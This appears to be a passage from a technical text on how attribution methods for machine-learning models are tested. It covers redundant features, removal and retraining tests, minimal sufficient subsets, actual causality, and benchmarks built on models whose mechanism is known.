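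Testing every combination of 20 features takes 1,048,576 evaluations. Removing each feature alone, keeping each feature alone and removing every pair takes only 230, but can miss groups of three or more. Suppose a model gives a warning for patients over 65 whose image carries a hospital mark, a hospital code or a scanner number, and these three features always agree. Removing one or two of them doesn't change the warning, and keeping only one of them doesn't produce it because the patient's age is missing. These tests show that age isn't enough by itself, but not what else the model needs. Removing all three hospital features together would show that it needs at least one of them.

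Measuring redundancy beforehand helps to find such groups. The three hospital features predict one another perfectly, so an investigator would test them as one group. If 20 features fall into five groups of four, there are 32 combinations of whole groups. Testing every combination inside each group, with the other groups left in place, adds at most 80 more. This shortcut relies on the model treating the groups roughly as units. If the model combines a member of one group with a member of another, these tests might not show it.

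Another shortcut is backward selection, which repeatedly removes whichever feature lowers the output least. For p features it takes about p²/2 evaluations, or 524,800 for a small image of 1,024 pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) made this practical for larger images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used one gradient calculation to rank all the remaining pixels and then removed k of them at once, which takes about p/k gradient calculations in total. Any such search follows only one path through the possible combinations of features. In model D, removing the mark and removing the lung signs are equally harmless at the start, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which one remains.

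### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value. Text models are a partial exception because they accept inputs of different lengths. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes occlusion, which replaces a word with a neutral value, from omission, which deletes the word and shortens the input. Either method can produce an input unlike any in the model's training data.

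The choice of replacement value can change the result completely. Each cell in the table below shows two outputs, the first after replacing only the mark and the second after replacing both features. Half the patients are sick. Where the replacement is random, the table shows the average output.

| Replacement | A: mark only | C: average | D: either suffices | E: both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
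| Zero | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average of the data | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Values from another patient | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Values predicted from the features left | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |

Zero works well here because it means the feature is absent, unlike in the earlier cases of a black mark and a heart rate.

If we replace both features with their averages, model D's output stays at 1 because 0.5 + 0.5 still reaches the cap. The joint removal test, which is supposed to catch redundancy, then suggests that D uses neither feature. Carter and colleagues nevertheless chose the average for their images, reasoning that it is presumably the least informative value for a trained classifier.

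Values from another patient are at least real, but when both features are removed together, the result depends on whether their replacements come from the same patient. The average output is 0.5 for both D and E if the mark and the lung signs come from the same patient, but 0.75 for D and 0.25 for E if they come from two different patients.

Predicting the removed mark from the lung signs fails in a different way. The prediction restores the mark's value of 1, as happens with conditional Shapley values, so no model's output changes, not even model A's.

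### The dilemma that redundancy creates

When the mark and the lung signs are perfectly redundant, any replacement for the mark either agrees with the lung signs, which restores the removed information, or disagrees with them, which makes the input off-distribution.

Off-distribution inputs can lower a model's accuracy for reasons other than lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived. The first network's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on such inputs.

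A useful control is to remove an equally large random set of features, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of their X-rays. This shows how much damage the editing does by itself. The control is rough because removing a hospital mark and removing a patch of lung may produce images that are unfamiliar to the network in different ways.

Replacing a removed feature with a value predicted from the other features avoids unfamiliar inputs but makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the mark matches the diagnosis in 90% of patients and the lung signs always match it. For a patient with both, the predicted mark is 1 with a probability of 0.9, so model A's average output falls by only 0.1, even though the model depends entirely on the mark. If the mark matched the diagnosis in 99% of patients, the output would fall by only 0.01.

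Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built the testing library described in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. It offers both kinds of replacement, with artificial data for which they can calculate the predicted values exactly. Like Chen and colleagues, they recommend independent replacement for questions about the model. One of their measures, faithfulness, is the correlation between a method's scores and the change in output when each feature in turn is replaced by its predicted value. In the hospital example all those changes are zero, so the correlation is undefined and can't be used to rate any attribution.

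### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to escape the dilemma by retraining the model on the altered inputs so that they would no longer be unfamiliar. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), evaluates an attribution method as follows:

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
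3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, and with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

A steep fall in accuracy is supposed to mean that the method found the important pixels. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores on three image datasets, with five networks per setting. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better than random.

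The retrained network is a different network, though, and it can learn from a redundant feature that wasn't removed. Suppose an attribution method correctly reports that model A uses only the mark. If we remove the mark from all images and retrain, the new model learns the lung signs and is right every time. If another method wrongly reports that A uses only the lung signs, and we remove those instead, the new model learns the mark and is also right every time. ROAR therefore gives the same result for the correct method and the incorrect one.

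Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every member of a fully redundant set is removed. They propose removing increasing fractions of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. In the hospital example, accuracy would fall to 50% once both features were gone. This drop would show that the data contain a redundant pair, but not which of the two features model A had been using.

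Their demonstration of the value of retraining can be read in the same way. They made artificial data with 16 features, all containing a shared noise term and four also containing the signal that determines the label. They then removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 were gone. Without retraining, it fell quickly, which they count as a failure of testing without retraining.

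But the 12 features are suppressor variables, like the empty corner of the X-ray. A linear model fitted to all 16 features will generally use them to cancel the shared noise, so its accuracy depends on them. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using only the other four. The quick fall therefore reflects what the first model used, and the flat line reflects what information remains in the data.

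Liu and colleagues later warned that retraining may give inaccurate evaluations when features are highly correlated. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that trends in ROAR scores partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the attribution method, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

### Keeping the top features instead

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues examined why ROAR rates well-founded methods below random. ROAR assumes that almost no information about the label remains once the top features are removed. This assumption can fail if features are redundant or if the model never learned some useful features. Cai and colleagues focus on another cause, which they call the sign issue.

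Removing features from the highest attribution score down leaves those with large negative scores until last, and these can be very informative. A classifier usually turns its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature that adds 1 to the raw score of the right class and 2 to that of every other class lowers the probability of the right class. The feature gets a negative attribution score although it is evidence for the right class, and a network retrained after the features with positive scores are gone can learn from it.

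Ranking features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, fixes this particular leak. Cai and colleagues note that redundant features with low scores would still leak information, so they turn the test around. Keep and retrain (KEAR) keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest and retrains, and higher accuracy is better. They also propose two cheaper versions:

- KAFT fine-tunes the original network on the altered images instead of training a new one.
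- KAFT-C fine-tunes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal values into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it runs about 100 times faster than KEAR.

One comparison of plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients used three small image collections with 90% of the pixels removed. All three methods did worse than random under ROAR, but integrated gradients consistently ranked first under the keep-first tests.

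They then combined KAFT-C with its opposite, which removes the features with the largest scores and fine-tunes the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the area between the two accuracy curves was 20.03 for integrated gradients, compared with 5.24 for SmoothGrad and −1.44 for plain gradients. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.50 with the ResNet50 network but only 3.31 with SwinT. A smoothed version of integrated gradients scored about 30 with both networks.

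This is an improvement on ROAR, but part of the evidence is circular. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to rank first, and when it did, they took that as support for their tests. The same ranking can't also be independent support for integrated gradients. The poor SwinT result is reassuring because it shows that the tests can contradict expectations.

KEAR does not solve the problem of redundant copies. For model A, a new model trained on either the mark alone or the lung signs alone predicts perfectly. KAFT-C can do better because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If those layers pass on only the mark, keeping only the lung signs gives the last layer the same values for every patient, and no fine-tuning can help. But if they pass on both features and the last layer gives the lung signs a weight of zero, fine-tuning can raise that weight, so the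 lung signs look useful even though the original model did not use them. KAFT-C therefore stays closer to the original model than KEAR does, but it tests which features reach the last layer in usable form, not which ones the model used.

### Minimal sufficient subsets

Keep-only tests also lead to a different kind of explanation, the minimal sufficient subset. This is a set of features that produces the same prediction with everything else removed, but no longer does so if we remove anything more. Model D has two such subsets for our patient, one containing only the mark and the other only the lung signs. Model E has one, which contains both.

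A list of all such subsets distinguishes "either suffices" from "both needed" without any scores, but the list is hard to find. Camburu notes that even checking that one subset of k features is minimal may take up to 2ᵏ queries, and that whether fewer would be enough is an open question. She adds that many methods return only one subset, which would hide the redundancy in model D.

Carter and colleagues used such subsets to study image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They ranked the pixels of each image by backward selection, kept the top 5%, and set the rest to the average. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three kinds of network, first when trained on full images and then when new networks were trained only on the reduced images.

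| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Selected 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The networks lost almost no accuracy on images with 95% of the pixels missing, and were slightly more confident on average than with the full images. Four people shown 100 such images identified 19.2% of them correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier confidently predicts a class from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

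The same was true on ImageNet, where an average of 9% of the image was enough for 90% confidence. For a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. A network trained on only 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images.

These results are strong evidence that the images contain a lot of redundant information, but weaker evidence about which pixels a network uses when given the whole image. Carter and colleagues write that classifiers can base their decisions on these subsets, but pixels can be sufficient on their own and still make no difference when the rest of the image is present, as with the mark in model D.

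The subset found also depends on the search algorithm. For ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how their algorithm broke ties. Their faster, gradient-based search found different subsets for the same classifiers. Both sets of pixels were sufficient, so neither could be the unique explanation.

The subsets also do not carry over from one network to another. A ResNet18 network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on them. New networks trained on the subsets nevertheless did very well. Some of that success may come from how the pixels were selected. The selection used the first network's predicted class, so the positions of the remaining pixels could reveal the class even if their colours did not. Comparing with random pixels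 doesn't rule this out, because random positions carry no such information.

Combining several networks into an ensemble made the sufficient subsets larger. Carter and colleagues suggest that an ensemble needs more pixels because it requires several independent signals at once. This is consistent with each network having learned its own selection of the many redundant features.

### A word that suffices but goes unread

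Removing features can also create redundancy that wasn't there. Camburu shows this with a hand-written model that rates the taste of a beer from a review. The model links each opinion word to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer, such as taste or smell, and outputs only the opinion linked to taste. For the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the model's rules give a taste score of 1, the maximum, based on the first "amazing".

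The two minimal sufficient subsets are "Tastes" with the first "amazing" and "Tastes" with the second. The second subset works only because "smell" is blanked out, which leaves taste as the nearest aspect. The model then links the second "amazing" to taste, which it never does on the full review.

In the review "Tastes good, refreshing", both opinion words have a positive score of 0.6, and the model gives the beer 0.6 if either is present. This review also has two minimal sufficient subsets, "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing", but here the opinion words are genuinely redundant.

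Single removal separates the two cases. If we blank out only the first "amazing", the second one is still matched to "smell", so the taste score drops from 1 to 0. If we blank out only "good", the score stays at 0.6. When a keep-only test finds two interchangeable features, we therefore also need to run a single-removal test, just as we need the joint and keep-only tests in addition to single removal in model D.

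The Shapley values also distinguish the two occurrences of "amazing", at 0.42 and 0.08. They are less clear for the genuinely redundant pair, "good" and "refreshing", which get 0.1 each, because a model that needed both words could also produce equal scores.

Minimal subsets can hide features as well as add them. Another of Camburu's models adds up the opinions on all aspects and limits the total to between −1 and 1. For a beer with an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), the total is 1. The words about appearance are enough to produce that total, so the minimal subset leaves out smell and taste, even though the model used both and their scores cancelled out.

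### Actual causes of an overdetermined prediction

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about causes. Under the usual test, the but-for test, which is also common in law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two causes are both present and either would have been enough. Andreas and Günther (2022) illustrate this with two neurons that fire together, either of which alone would make a third fire. Single removal is the same as the but-for test, and Model D is a case of overdetermination.

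Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that handles these cases. It starts from a causal model, which lists the variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X has the values x, and the outcome occurs.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
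- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In model D, setting the mark to 0 leaves the output at 1, whether or not we hold the lung signs at their actual value. The mark alone is therefore not a cause, and neither are the lung signs alone. Setting both to 0 changes the output, so the pair is a cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". Rosenberg and Glymour use "partial cause" in *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, their review of his later book.

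Earlier versions of the definition also allowed us to hold other variables at values they did not have. With the lung signs set to 0, the mark makes a difference in D, so it would count as a cause by itself. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates that any part of a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under the earlier ones.

To apply the definition to a numerical output, we have to decide what counts as the outcome. Suppose it is an output of at least 0.5.

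| Model | Minimal sufficient subsets | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|
| A and F | {mark} | {mark} |
| B | {lungs} | {lungs} |
| C and D | {mark} and {lungs} | {mark, lungs} |
| E | {mark, lungs} | {mark} and {lungs} |

The two columns are swapped between D and E, the models that use both features. Either feature is sufficient on its own in D, so only the two together are a cause, whereas E needs both features, so each one is a cause on its own.

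The result also depends on the threshold. If we raise it to 0.6, one feature is no longer enough in model C, and C moves from D's row to E's. A yes/no outcome discards the size of the output, which distinguishes C from both D and E.

### A loan applicant with more than enough risk

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) apply the modified definition to neural networks whose inputs affect one another. Their main example is a network that rates loan applicants as high risk if its score is at least 0.5. Its inputs are five yes/no features: high income, negative cashflow, high expenses, unsecured exposure (a loan without security) and whether there is a guarantor. In a separate causal model, income affects expenses, income and expenses affect cashflow, and cashflow and the guarantor affect unsecured exposure.

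The first applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, with no guarantor and no unsecured exposure, and scores 0.66. Changing high expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause by themselves. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if we hold unsecured exposure fixed. Otherwise, under the equations for this applicant, removing the negative cashflow switches unsecured exposure on, which keeps the rating high and hides the effect of the change.

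The second applicant has low income, high expenses and unsecured exposure, but also a guarantor and no negative cashflow. If we treat the five features as independent, changing any one of them leaves the rating at high risk. The causes are three pairs: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure. The "at least two" model has the same pattern, since its prediction stays the same when any one of three features is removed but changes when two are.

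The result for the same network changes when we include the relations between the features. Income becomes a cause by itself, because raising this applicant's income also switches high expenses off. Expenses and exposure remain a joint cause when we hold cashflow fixed.

Strobel and colleagues regard the independent version as misleading because it doesn't show that one change to the applicant's circumstances would be enough to flip the rating. That criticism is right for an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision. For an investigator who wants to know how the network combines its inputs, the independent version is more direct because it shows that no single input flips the rating. The other version's result depends on both the network's behaviour and an account of household finances, which Strobel and colleagues assume is correct.

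The same choice affects the number of explanations. In a case study of a network that flags households in the US food assistance programme for review, ignoring the relations between features raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious under the causal model. Even with the relations included, the prediction had more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of 115 completed runs on artificial problems, so a tool that reports only one cause would usually miss others.

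Exact searches take a lot of computation because each variable can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left to follow its equation. With n variables, that gives up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 23 trillion for 28 variables. Strobel and colleagues test small sets first, skip any set that contains a cause they have already found, and calculate bounds on the network's output that settle many combinations at once. Their search took a median of 34.5 seconds with 28 variables. With 32, most runs did not finish within three minutes, so the method is far too slow for an image with thousands of pixels.

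### When one cause gets there first

The definition can also handle preemption, but the causal model must then include intermediate events as well as inputs and outputs. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, the throws play identical roles. Halpern therefore adds variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock does not hit, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Under the definition, her throw is then a cause and Billy's is not.

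The two programs for model D, one that adds the features and one that checks the mark first, raise the same problem. If the causal model includes only the features and the output, the features count as a joint cause in both programs. For the program that checks the mark first, we can add an internal variable that is 1 if the program reads the lung signs and finds them. For a patient with both features, this variable is 0 because the program stops at the mark. If we hold it at 0 and remove the mark, the output is 0, so the mark alone now counts as the cause.

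Removing features cannot justify adding that variable, so an investigator would have to find the corresponding step inside the model.

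## Testing attribution methods on models whose mechanism is known

To check an attribution method directly, we need a model for which we already know the right answer. Researchers have obtained such models in three ways, and each guarantees something different:

- They design data in which only certain features predict the label, then train a network on it. This guarantees which features are informative, but not which of them the network uses.
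- They design data on which no network can reach a high accuracy without a planted feature. High accuracy then proves that the network uses that feature.
- They set the network's weights by hand, so they know every step of its calculation.

### Designing only the data

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature and computed an output for each map by applying a separate function to the temperature at each point and summing the results. They then trained a network to reproduce the output and compared heatmaps from several attribution methods with each point's known contribution.

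Because this function is additive, integrated gradients would return the known contributions if applied to the function itself, with a baseline at which every contribution is zero. But the benchmark applies each method to the trained network. Temperatures at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so a network can fit the output closely while shifting some of one point's contribution to its neighbour. A mismatch with the known contributions could mean that the method is wrong, or that it correctly describes a network that learned a different function.

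Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used small images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each contains one or two shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L, on a noisy background. There are four classification problems:

- Linear: one class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shapes scale the background instead of adding to it.
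- Moving shapes: the T or the L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- Exclusive-or: every image has both shapes, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted) or opposite signs.

The answer key marks the pixels that belong to the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative problems, it marks the positions of both the T and the L in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

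These marked pixels are highly redundant in the linear problem. The T and the L each predict the label, and each shape has 256 pixels that all carry the same signal plus noise. In the exclusive-or problem, neither shape alone predicts the label, because each is positive in half the images of each class and negative in the other half.

Clark and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, from a linear model to a convolutional network, and counted a problem as learned if test accuracy reached 80%. They ran sixteen attribution methods and compared the results with four maps made without using the model: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than the random numbers and the edge detectors. Explanations also differed greatly between kinds of classifier. We would expect this if the classifiers relied on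 different redundant features, but errors in the attribution methods could have the same effect.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use only some of the marked pixels, and that an explanation showing only those would be equally correct. One of their measures allows for this by taking the share of total attribution that falls on marked pixels. If a network used only the T, a method that highlighted only the T would get a perfect score of 1, but so would a method that highlighted only the L, which the network ignored.

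### A network that learned only part of the design

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a trained network can depart from what its designers intended. The researchers made one training image for each of two classes. The first image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The central and edge objects are perfectly redundant.

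The trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge objects remained. With only the central objects, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Scoring against an answer key that marked all the objects would have penalised an attribution method for leaving out the central ones.

Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that the network completely ignored the central objects. A network that gave the edge object a weight of 0.6 and the central object a weight of 0.4, and needed a total of 0.5 to recognise the class, would succeed with the edge alone and fail with the centre alone, although it uses both. Training on one image per class is also an extreme case. The experiment still refutes the assumption that a network with perfect accuracy must rely on every feature its designers provided.

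Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in a benchmark that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020. Its images showed dogs and birds against backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, and only the background counted as a correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these images and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both.

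### When the answer key describes the data

Scoring against the XAI-TRIS ground truth can also count a correct attribution as wrong. Clark and colleagues hold that suppressor variables should receive no attribution, a view disputed earlier. One of their backgrounds is smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels share much of their noise, so a network can detect a shape more easily by subtracting the noise just outside it. A method that assigns importance to those outside pixels scores lower, even when the network does use them.

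The penalty can be large, as with the X-ray model that subtracts the brightness of an empty corner from the brightness of the lungs. Its gradients, 1 for the lungs and −1 for the corner, describe the model exactly. But if we ignore the signs, half of the attribution goes to the corner, which the key treats as irrelevant.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method, PatternLocal, that is meant to remove such credit. It has three steps:

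1. Fit a linear model to the network's output around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Apply this linear model to the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and call the result ỹ.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with ỹ in those examples: ai = Cov(xi, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate.

Their worked example has two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a noise term d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier uses (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2, so x3 is a suppressor that only cancels noise. At the input (2, 1, 1), the gradients of this product with respect to x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 1 and −1, so x3 gets a quarter of the total absolute gradient.

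The local linear model is therefore ỹ = 2x1 + x2 − x3, up to a constant. Substituting the signals cancels the noise and leaves 2s1 + s2. Since x3 consists only of noise, its covariance with ỹ and its PatternLocal score are both zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods on XAI-TRIS and reduced false positives. They first tuned every method's settings on the benchmark's validation images. This tuning requires known correct explanations, which people trying to explain a real model don't have.

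PatternLocal reduces the attribution of a feature that the model uses to cancel noise, but it assigns attribution to an unused copy of a predictive feature. In the hospital example, the mark and the lung signs always agree, so for model A both have the same covariance with ỹ = x1. With λ = 0, both score 1, although the model ignores the lung signs. Models B, C and F get the same scores.

### Making accuracy prove reliance

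Zhou and colleagues avoid assuming that a network has learned a feature by making the feature necessary. For a task with two classes, their procedure is:

1. Keep each example's original label with probability r, and flip it otherwise.
2. Plant a feature that follows the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image and none on the negative ones.
3. Train a network on the altered data and measure its accuracy on new examples.

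A network that ignores the watermark can at best identify the original label and predict whether it was flipped, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r). If r = 0.5, the original image gives no information about the new label, and the limit is 50%. A network whose expected accuracy is above the limit must be using the watermark.

A network could still exceed the ceiling by chance on a small test set. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, the binomial probability of getting at least 95% right without the watermark is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. With r = 0.9, the probability is about 0.8%, so the proof needs a larger test set.

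The network may also rely on the absence of a watermark, so the answer key includes every place where a watermark could have appeared, even in images without one.

With r = 0.5, this design removes the redundancy between the planted feature and the rest of the image. Redundancy remains within the planted feature, since a network might recognise a watermark by a single letter. This doesn't affect the score, which sums attribution over the whole region. The benchmark can therefore show that a method finds the right region, but not that it finds the right pixels inside it.

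### Results for saliency maps, attention and rationales

Zhou and colleagues tested five methods for producing saliency maps, which display attribution scores as an image. They planted a blur, a brightness change, a colour shift, noise or a watermark in images of similar bird species, then trained 100 networks to tell the species apart, with r = 0.5. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the networks, so almost all of the attribution in those networks should have fallen in the planted region.

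None of the five methods achieved this consistently. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. The other four were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and GradCAM, which scores areas of an image by the activity in a late layer of the network. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also gave more attribution to larger watermarks, although small ones are harder for people to spot without help.

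For text, they used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so only the articles predicted the label. The articles in a review are perfectly redundant, so a network needs to read only one.

The first kind of text model used attention, a set of weights that determines how much each position in the text contributes to the prediction. Eleven networks all exceeded 97% accuracy, but on average only 10.3% of their attention fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. In another test, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. These received 12.0% of the attention, while the non-predictive articles in the first half received about 12.6%.

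This is good evidence against reading attention weights as attributions to words, but weaker evidence that the networks attended to the wrong information. These networks combine each word with its context before applying attention, so the position of a neighbouring word can also carry information about an article.

The second kind was a rationale model, which selects some words and then makes its prediction from those alone. When all the articles were informative, two versions of this model selected them almost perfectly, except for one at the lowest selection rate. When only half the articles were informative, the models still selected articles almost exclusively, but they included useless ones and missed some useful ones. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good selections, made these errors more often. Missing a redundant article doesn't harm the prediction, but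 selecting a useless one suggests to the reader that it mattered.

### Letting the redundancy back in

Zhou and colleagues also raised r from 0.5 to 1. As r increases, the original image becomes more informative and therefore more redundant with the planted feature. A network can then divide its reliance between the two in many ways, so no single score is correct.

They used Shapley values to set a range of acceptable scores. The payoff is the accuracy a network can achieve when it knows only the planted feature M, only the original image O, both or neither. For a perfect network, the accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with M, 1 with both, and at most r with O. The share of credit for M is then

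½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a(O))] / 0.5 = 1.5 − a(O) ≥ 1.5 − r,

where a(O) is the accuracy with only the original image. At r = 0.5, the planted feature should get all the credit, and at r = 0.8 it should get at least 70%. SHAP scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. Gradient scores stayed in the acceptable range only for images with the watermark, and many other combinations of method and planted feature did not follow the expected pattern.

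This standard has the same weakness as conditional Shapley values. It assigns an accuracy of 1 to knowing the planted feature because that feature determines the label, whether or not the network uses it. At r = 1, a network could ignore the watermark, and a method that correctly gave it zero attribution would fall outside the acceptable range of 50% or more. Zhou and colleagues note that their calculation follows mechanically from the definition and leave open whether it is reasonable.

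### Comparing a feature's importance to two models

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ask only for which of two models a feature should be more important. They made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, in every combination. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, tasks on which random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

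| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Objects and scenes are independent in these data, so they are not redundant. A good method should give the object's pixels more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. GradCAM showed the largest difference among the methods that score pixels. TCAV, which scores a concept such as "dog" instead of individual features, did slightly better.

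A second set of ten networks does involve redundancy. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and varied how many of the nine other scene types also had a dog in every picture. When only bamboo forests have dogs, either the dog or the forest is enough to identify the scene, but when all ten scene types have them, the dog carries no information about the scene. The table gives the accuracy on bamboo forests for four of the networks.

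| Scenes that contain dogs | With the dog | Without the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% |

The network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests used the dog, but could still recognise most forests without the dog. Across all ten networks, GradCAM and TCAV followed the drops in accuracy most closely. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, highlighted the dog's edges almost equally in every network.

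Yang and Kim measured the dog's importance after training instead of assuming it from the design, an advantage over benchmarks that design only the data. But they measured it by removing the dog alone. A network like model D, which needs the dog or the forest but not both, would lose no accuracy without the dog, so this test would wrongly count the dog as unimportant. Zhou and colleagues add that images with missing objects or scenes are off-distribution, so part of a drop in accuracy may come from the images being unfamiliar.

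Yang and Kim's last test adds a dog-like patch, adjusted until it barely changes the network's output. They expect the attribution in that area to change by no more than 10%. Plain gradients and GradCAM did best, while most other methods gave the patch much more attribution in over 80% of images. Giving such a patch more attribution isn't necessarily an error when evidence is redundant. In model D, for instance, adding the lung signs when the mark is already present doesn't change the output, although either is enough alone.

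### A network built to count colours

To know exactly what a network does, Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand. The images in their main test contain four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. It does this in three steps:

1. Detect the colour of each pixel. For a whole number x, the network computes ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1), which is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Combining two such tests identifies an exact value. Another unit outputs 1 only if the red, green and blue values all match.
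2. Add up the matching pixels for each colour.
3. Convert the totals into probabilities.

The correct attribution is 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other colours, and 0 for the background. Zhang and colleagues combine precision (how much of the attribution falls on the right pixels) and recall (how much of the right area it covers) into an F1 score, and set 0.5 as the passing score.

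| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT | Passes if we ignore signs; fails for positive or negative pixels separately |
| Integrated gradients | Passes with the grey background as baseline; fails with black |
| Occlusion | Passes with the grey background as baseline; fails with black |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how the software divides the image into segments |
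| GradCAM, extremal perturbations and IBA | Pass for positive pixels only, against a blurred answer key |

The grey background has the value 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person could hardly tell it from black. But Zhang and colleagues built the network to respond unpredictably to any colour other than the background and the four targets, including black, to imitate how a trained network responds to unfamiliar inputs. They knew the right baseline because they had chosen it, which is rarely possible with a trained network.

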